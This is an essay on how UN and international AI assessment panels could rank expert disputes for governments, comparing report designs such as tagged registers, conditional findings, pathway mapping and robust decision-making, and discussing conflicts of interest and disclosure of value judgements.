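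The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes Lauren Lovelace of the US mission as saying AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two Americans sit on the Panel in their personal capacity, so they can't speak for their government's priorities.

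The United States objects to the Panel as a whole, so leaving disputes unranked wouldn't satisfy it. But its rejection of the Panel makes any ranking on behalf of all governments harder to defend, because the country has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

Supporters of the Panel also had views on what it should prioritize. China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's wanted developing countries to be heard. In November, the Panel issued a brief on capacity-building. It may have chosen that topic independently of China's request, since many other developing countries care about it and the founding resolution stresses it. Without a published method for choosing topics, outsiders can't tell whether the request made a difference.

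The United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish these procedures. This request was more useful here because published procedures would let governments judge a ranking without having to approve it. Ten months later, the Panel does not appear to have published them.

Ukraine objected to one member, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert managed a leading state-owned bank and might therefore have a conflict of interest.

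### Donors and conflicts of interest

Conflicts of interest matter more for a ranking than for a finding. If the Panel reports a fall in early-career employment, other economists can check the data. No dataset shows whether a dispute about employment should come before one about market concentration, so readers depend more on the judgement of the people who set the order. A company that dislikes a finding about concentration may only need to get it moved to page 50, where fewer people are likely to read it.

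The founding resolution requires nominees to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them. It doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures, though it does call for voluntary contributions to be public. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. They object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from help in kind, but they say this is not evidence of capture.

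Oweke notes that four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. These ties don't show that the donors influenced the Panel's work. But the UN's acknowledgement makes it harder to ask governments to trust an unexplained ranking, especially since Guterres had told the members that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial and trusted.

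Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules about when members must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular output. They prefer the European Medicines Agency's searchable public database of individual declarations to the IPCC's confidential review by a committee. These measures would make it easier to trust the people who set the Panel's priorities, but wouldn't show that governments had authorised those people to set them.

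### The Safety Report's Chair

The *International AI Safety Report* has an even weaker claim to rank disagreements on behalf of governments. Its Chair, Bengio, has the final say, and no assembly of governments elected him or can overrule him.

On the other hand, the Safety Report needs less authority because it claims less. It is the work of a named Chair and his writing team, so readers know whose judgement they are getting, and a government that dislikes their priorities can ignore them or commission another report. Bengio could list five disputes he considers especially important for decisions, give his reasons and make clear that the list is his own selection and that governments haven't endorsed it.

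Bommasani thinks the Report should keep to summarising evidence and not also try to form a scientific consensus, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. Ranking disagreements for governments would add another task, and the Report would probably take even longer.

Two facts complicate the comparison with an editor. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so a government that objects to his priorities may face the same ones there. The Report also may not remain an informal project, because the UK government is providing its secretariat only temporarily. If an intergovernmental organisation takes it over, officials will be more likely to treat the Chair's ranking as official, and the Report will need the same kind of authority as the UN Panel.

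### When a ranking would be defensible

A panel may safely rank one dispute above another if the first matters at least as much to every government and more to some. The panel doesn't have to judge which governments count for more, but it still has to find out what governments are deciding. This rule will probably produce only a partial order, with many disputes that the panel can't rank against one another.

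The panel needs some form of permission to set the rest of the order. Before it starts ranking, it should ask governments which decisions they face, and make a particular effort to hear from small governments. It should be free to add options that no government mentioned. Asking governments to vote on the order would be less useful, since majority preferences can form a cycle.

The panel should also publish its rule for turning these decisions into an order before applying it. The rule could borrow from the IPBES criteria, for example by giving priority to disputes that affect urgent decisions in several regions. Members with a financial stake in a topic should not help rank it. Governments should be able to publish objections to the order alongside the report, and the panel should have to answer them, but it shouldn't have to change the order or negotiate over its findings. For this to work,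 the lowest-ranked disputes must stay on the record, because governments can't object to the ranking of disputes they don't know about.

The UN Panel's next report is due in May 2027, at the Dialogue whose co-chairs are to consult governments about priorities. If the Panel waited for the results of that consultation, it could not publish its first authorised ranking before 2028. Until then, it could publish a provisional ranking under its own name and give its reasons.

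Some governments would reject even a careful ranking. The United States objects to the Panel itself, so a better procedure is unlikely to change its position. The Panel could still rank disputes for the governments that took part, but it shouldn't describe the result as a ranking for all governments. It would also have to work out from public sources which decisions the US government faces, even though those decisions affect everyone who uses American models.

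Wealthy countries that opposed any channel for government influence might see asking governments to submit decisions as such a channel. The ozone panels suggest that governments can set questions without controlling the answers. The worry is still reasonable, because a government could submit only decisions that draw attention away from its own weak points. That is one reason to let the panel add decisions to the list. Governments that share India's concern about targeted climate reports might instead object that a ranking based on their decisions comes too close to telling them what to decide.

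The strictest critics believe that only states may weigh one state's interests against another's, so they would accept nothing beyond the partial order. This position is consistent, but the panel would still have to print the remaining disputes in some order, and the critics would need to say which one.

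## Report designs that combine cruxes with a full record

A panel can publish a short list of cruxes and still keep every serious dispute on record. Connecting the two is harder, because a minister should be able to read two pages while an official with a different problem can find the dispute that matters to her. The panel can organise such a report around disagreements, using a tagged register or conditional findings, or it can start from policies, either mapping several or looking for the circumstances in which one would fail.

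### A tagged register

A register lists every serious dispute and tags each one with the decisions it affects. For each dispute, the panel first records the main positions and roughly how many experts hold each one. It then checks whether the dispute would change any of the decisions that governments have described, and records the options it considered. A short summary at the front covers the disputes that are cruxes and links to their entries. When a policy or its cost changes, the panel repeats the check and keeps the old result.

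An entry for the severity question in the licensing example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dispute | If release enables serious harm, would that harm cost 30 or 60? |
| Expert opinion | About evenly divided |
| Decision affected | Whether to require licences for open-weight models |
| Options compared | Licensing, or doing nothing |
| Options not tested | Monitoring |
| Licensing burden of 10 | No effect |
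| Licensing burden of 20 | Crux, but only while nobody knows whether release enables serious harm |
| Licensing burden of 50 | Matters only if release turns out to enable serious harm |
| Test again if | The burden changes, or monitoring becomes possible |

Tagging disagreements only as "crux" or "not a crux" would mislead the governments with burdens of 20 and 50. If research established that release enables serious harm, the severity question would stop mattering at a burden of 20, because licensing would be worthwhile at either severity figure, but it would start to matter at a burden of 50.

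Large assessments already have layers, but the shorter layers leave out a lot. Elabbar describes six stages that an IPCC finding passes through from the research literature to the shortest summary. The 2007 assessment condensed eight chapters on regional climate risks into a single table. If the chapters were tagged, an official could search them for the risks that affect her decision, including those the table left out.

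The main drawback is the amount of testing. A panel with 200 disputes and 30 decisions would have 6,000 combinations to check. AI models could draft many of the tags, although panel members would have to review them. The panel could also leave most combinations untested if it said so. Readers need to be able to tell "not tested" from "no effect", because a government that assumes an untested dispute has no effect may ignore one that would change its policy.

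### Conditional findings

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues for "plural and conditional" advice. In *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010), advice is plural if it sets out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional if it explains which assumptions, values or questions each one depends on. A panel could apply this to cruxes by writing separate findings for governments in different positions. For the severity question, it might write:

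> These findings are for a government that wants the lowest expected loss, can either license open-weight models or do nothing, and puts the chance that release enables serious harm at 40%. If licensing would impose a burden of 10, experts' disagreement about the severity of harm does not affect your choice. If the burden would be 20, the disagreement does affect it, because licensing has the lower expected loss if serious harm would cause a loss of 60, and doing nothing has the lower expected loss if it would cause a loss of 30. If the burden would be 50, the disagreement matters only once you know that release enables serious harm, in which case licensing has the lower loss if the harm would cause a loss of 60. If you count harm from misuse at half these figures, the findings apply to you with your burden doubled.

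An official who knows her country's burden can use this quickly. But a government with a burden of 27 can't safely infer its answer from the findings for 20 and 50. At 27, the severity question wouldn't affect its choice, whatever it learned about the harm question. The panel should therefore give ranges where it can, or keep the calculation in a register that supports the findings.

Stirling's case for this kind of advice rests partly on 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, but their results differed from one another by several orders of magnitude. A government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Experts who agree on all the evidence may also recommend different policies because they are answering different questions. At a burden of 50, an expert asked which policy is safest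 will choose licensing, while one asked which has the lowest expected loss will choose to do nothing.

His main precedent is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates and publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons. The precedent is encouraging, but the members' differences are easy to compare because they all pursue the same inflation target and vote on the same interest rate, whereas governments reading an AI assessment have different aims and powers.

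The UK's 2003 scientific review of genetically modified (GM) crops is a closer match. Its report discussed gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and gave "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling, who took part, thinks this helped supporters and critics of the crops work together, because neither side had to win. But the minutes documented covert attempts to damage his career, and he wrote in 2010 that nobody had repeated the experiment.

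Some officials dislike advice of this kind. In 1999, with funding from the consumer goods company Unilever, Stirling and colleagues mapped how leading scientific advisers' rankings of GM crop policies depended on the way each adviser framed the options. Several civil servants told Stirling the results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, was pleased to see the alternatives laid out. Stirling concludes that the people around the decision-maker were the real obstacle. One minister's reaction is weak evidence for that, and civil servants who have to draft regulations quickly may be right that they can't use such results.

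### Mapping policy pathways

In *Cartography of policy paths*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) compare assessment experts to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. The experts describe several *policy pathways*, each combining aims with the measures for achieving them, and leave the choice to governments.

In their model, researchers and the people affected first define the problem together, including any rival ways of framing it. The researchers then identify possible measures and study their consequences, including side effects on other aims. They publish these policy pathways with the uncertainties and value judgements behind each one. Public debate and the decision take place outside the assessment. Afterwards, researchers examine what the chosen policy did, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

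The model's most distinctive feature is that learning about the effects of policy measures can change a government's aims. Suppose a government wants to limit warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible, and uses carbon taxes and subsidies that lead to a lot of bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices and release greenhouse gases through changes in land use. The government might then add food security to its aims, or even reconsider the 2°C target.

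The formal test for a crux can't detect this because it holds the decision-maker's aims fixed. In the licensing example, a government that cares only about misuse and compliance costs might learn that licensing would push its hospitals to switch from open-weight models on their own computers to services abroad, sending patient data out of the country. If the government decides that this matters, a dispute about how well foreign providers protect data may become a crux.

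A map can also show where opponents support the same measure for different reasons. A government that fears catastrophe and one that mainly fears fraud might both want companies to report serious AI incidents.

The panel still has to choose which pathways to map. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and they want policymakers and other stakeholders to help choose. They say their model already guides the IPCC's work on reducing emissions to some extent. They cite a 2011 report, which compared rival views of bioenergy, and the 2014 assessment, which examined different levels of ambition. Edenhofer co-chaired the group that wrote both, so he isn't a neutral judge. An IPCC scientist later criticised the 2014 assessment for including negative emissions without full transparency, which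 the model treats as essential.

The authors describe the mapping as "an immense and time-consuming effort". According to SWP, the IPCC's sixth assessment needed more than 700 selected authors and thousands of expert reviewers between 2015 and 2023. With 40 members, the UN Panel on AI could probably map one or two decisions a year, such as how to treat open-weight models, but not all of AI policy.

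### Robust decision-making

Robust decision-making is a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research institute. They designed it for *deep uncertainty*, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. Instead of starting with a forecast, it starts with a policy that somebody is considering and looks for the conditions in which it would fail:

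1. Officials and analysts list their aims, the candidate policies and the facts they are unsure about.
2. A computer model estimates how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for a few conditions that describe most of the failures.
4. They revise the policy, or compare it with others, and run the model again.

Weaver explains in *Climate related Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the decision becomes a filter for which futures matter most. A crux-focused report uses the decision to filter disagreements in much the same way.

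The government with a licensing burden of 10 could test monitoring in nine futures, which combine three levels of harm from release (no serious harm, 30 or 60) with three levels of effectiveness (monitoring prevents 20%, 50% or 80% of the harm). If monitoring counts as failing when it does worse than the best option by more than 5, it fails in the four futures where release enables serious harm and monitoring prevents half of it or less. Failure therefore depends on both disputes, and the search can find these futures without anyone assigning a probability.

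The choice of 5 is a value judgement, though, and it affects which disagreements appear. With a limit of 2, monitoring that prevents 80% of the harm also fails if the harm is 60, but not if it is 30, so the dispute about severity matters again.

Lempert and his colleague David Groves applied the method to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier east of Los Angeles. They reported in 2010 that the plan could lead to high costs if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Letting the agency update its plan as conditions changed avoided many of the high-cost outcomes, and expanding groundwater storage and recycling sooner avoided more.

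These were simulated outcomes, so they don't show how far the agency's real risk would fall. The result also depended on the agency being able to act later. A water agency can add storm-water capture when shortages approach, but a government that waits for evidence of harm can't recall an open-weight model. Hydrologists also have decent models of rivers and aquifers, while nobody has a comparable model of how criminals will use AI. For most AI policies, a panel could also ask when a policy would fail, but it would have to answer with expert judgement.

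### How the designs compare

No study appears to have tested these designs on the same readers, so the following ratings are judgements:

| Design | Reading time | Openness about option choice | Fit to different governments | Use for later decisions | Cost to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged register | Short for the summary, longer for a search | High if each tag lists the options | Good if the panel tests small states' decisions | Best, because unused disputes stay on record | Moderate, but never ends |
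| Conditional findings | Shortest for a reader who fits a condition | High, since each finding states the options | Good for the conditions listed, poor for others | Weak without a record behind them | Low for each decision |
| Pathway mapping | Long | High for the pathways included | Good, especially where aims differ | Fair, but a new option needs a new map | Very high |
| Robust decision-making | Short results, long technical background | High, since it starts from named policies | Best for one government at a time | Fair while the policy is still an option | High, because it needs a model |

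The register and the conditional findings work well together because the findings are quick to read and the register covers the many situations they leave out. Both use the same tests, so a panel that has prepared one has done most of the work for the other. Pathway mapping and robust decision-making are better reserved for a few decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect many countries.

### Are there too many choices to hand back?

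All four designs try to leave value judgements to governments. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, a chapter of the 2017 book *Exploring Inductive Risk*, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argue that this can't work. They criticise Pielke's honest broker, who widens the range of options, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch's pathways. Both models propose that scientists can defer value-laden decisions to policymakers, as Hicks explains in a review of the book. Havstad and Brown reply that "choice amplification" makes the space of possible pathways impossible to navigate without making such decisions. Experts therefore have to make many of them before policymakers see anything.

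An author has to decide which studies to trust, how to group countries, how far ahead to look and what counts as serious harm. Twenty yes-or-no choices of this kind allow more than a million versions of a report. If the panel shows governments five of those versions, it has made nearly all the choices itself.

Elabbar gives an example from the IPCC's 2014 report. Its authors wanted a figure showing the emissions caused by what countries consume. Over two years they produced seven versions across 14 drafts and responded to about 300 review comments. The versions had different scientific strengths and favoured different political conclusions. The choice also depended on three other figures, because all four had to be consistent with each other. Governments then deleted all four at the meeting in Berlin. Elabbar argues that explaining every choice wouldn't have let ministers undo the ones they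 disliked, because redrawing the figure required specialist knowledge of carbon accounting.

Experts can't always guess what governments would choose, either. The summary of a 2019 IPCC report on oceans and ice initially omitted a figure showing that emissions in the next few decades could commit the world to five metres of additional sea-level rise, long after 2100. Michael Oppenheimer, who helped write the report, told Elabbar it was uncertain how many policymakers cared about anything beyond 2100.

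A panel may make some value judgements without knowing it, and it can't hand those back. *On elephants and octopuses* reports Stephen John's argument that scientific methods contain assumptions about what matters, which researchers adopt without noticing. These assumptions are hard to separate from the purely scientific parts of the advice.

The objection succeeds against anyone who promises to hand every value judgement back to policymakers. Edenhofer and Kowarsch don't quite promise that, since they accept that facts and values are always entangled and that experts have to narrow the range of pathways. The disagreement is about whether the choice left to policymakers is large enough to be worth having.

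### Disclosing the largest choices

A panel can reply that it needs to disclose only the choices that affect the result most. It can find them by changing one assumption at a time and checking whether its advice changes.

The sample entry for the severity question assumes that release has a 40% chance of enabling serious harm. That assumption can go in an annex, because at 35% all three governments would make the same choices and the question would matter to them in the same circumstances. The entry also assumes, like the rest of the licensing example, that licences prevent all harm. If they prevented only half, the government with a burden of 10 would face an expected loss of 19 with licensing and 18 without, so it would no longer license, and the severity question would become a crux for it.

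Leaving out monitoring makes a similar difference. If monitoring is available, the severity question becomes a crux at a burden of 10. At 20 it matters only after the government has learned that release enables serious harm, and at 50 it never matters. The panel should therefore state on the first page the assumptions that licences work perfectly and that nobody can monitor.

Two disclosures won't overwhelm a minister, and she doesn't need to recalculate anything to ask whether her country could monitor instead. Elabbar's worry about specialist knowledge applies less to choices like these than to carbon accounting methods.

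Havstad has expressed a similar concern with priorities. A philosopher's 2016 blog post, *the scope and force of epistemic risk*, quotes her as wanting to identify the "extremely risky decisions" that people now make without proper ethical consideration. An argument that treats nearly every scientific choice as value-laden doesn't help her find them. She and Brown don't think scientists should stop advising, and they propose reforms to scientific advice in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*.

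Changing one assumption at a time can still miss small choices that matter only in combination, just as testing disputes separately can miss a joint crux. The panel also can't test assumptions that nobody has noticed. Reviewers from other disciplines and countries may notice some of them, which is one reason for the panel to publish its list before the report is final.

Disclosure also works only if readers understand it. *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter in the same book as Havstad and Brown's, argues that scientists can leave value judgements to decision-makers if their methods add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. The chapter finds that climate science meets these conditions poorly. AI probably meets them even less well, because many of the relevant probabilities come from small groups of forecasters who disagree.

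Even so, partial disclosure is better than none. Stirling similarly argues that plural advice helps make political manipulation visible, even though it doesn't prevent it.

### Letting governments and dissenting authors add cruxes

Disclosure is more useful if readers can act on it, so a panel could let any government add a crux to the register if it names the decision, lists its options and explains how different answers would change its choice. The panel would check the reasoning and state how many experts hold each view, but couldn't reject an entry for being unimportant. Governments couldn't remove entries. This would reverse the arrangement in Berlin, where governments could delete findings but not add them.

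A right to add entries will mostly benefit governments with staff to use it. Elabbar found that 89% of the 3,035 government comments on the summary of the 2019 report on oceans and ice came from developed countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany together accounted for almost 40%. To include other governments, the panel's staff would need to contact small ministries, ask what they are deciding and draft entries for them to correct.

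Some governments might use their right to add entries to the register to make settled science look disputed. Stating the balance of expert opinion reduces this risk, as does keeping government entries out of the summary unless they pass the panel's own tests. A limit on entries would also help, since even two a year from each UN member would add up to 386.

A minority of authors could have the same right. On a panel of 40, for example, a dispute might go in the summary, marked as a minority addition, if four members agreed. This threshold would prevent a single objector from filling the summary with personal complaints, while still letting a small group of economists or child-safety specialists include a dispute in their field that the majority wanted to leave out. The attempts to damage Stirling's career suggest that some dissenters will need protection. The panel could publish the number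 of members behind an addition and their expertise without naming them, as long as someone independent had checked their financial interests.

### Listing omissions and the reasons for them

The panel should also publish a list of the disputes it considered but left out, with a reason for each. It might have found too little evidence, judged the subject to be outside its mandate, or found no decision that depended on the answer. These reasons call for different responses. If the panel overlooked a decision that a government faces, the government can correct that in one email, while a lack of evidence may take years of research to fix.

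No list of disputes can cover everything. Elabbar cites an estimate that the IPCC couldn't assess roughly 80% of the peer-reviewed climate research published during its fifth assessment cycle, and notes that how IPCC authors chose what to include remains largely undocumented. AI research also appears faster than any panel can read it. A panel can list only the disputes its members discussed, but it can publish its search terms, languages and cut-off dates to help readers judge what it may have missed. For example, if the panel searched only in English, readers will know that it may have missed disputes among researchers who publish in Chinese or Portuguese.

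A company could also cite a dispute on such a list as proof of bias, and a journalist could present a routine decision about scope as a cover-up. Panel members might respond by writing vague reasons, such as "limited relevance", which would defeat the list's purpose. To prevent this, the panel could require members who omit a dispute as irrelevant to name the decisions and options they tested. For the severity question at a burden of 10, the reason would take one sentence: "We compared licensing with doing nothing, assumed that licences prevent all harm, and found that the answer would not change the choice." An official whose country can monitor would then know that the conclusion might not apply to her.
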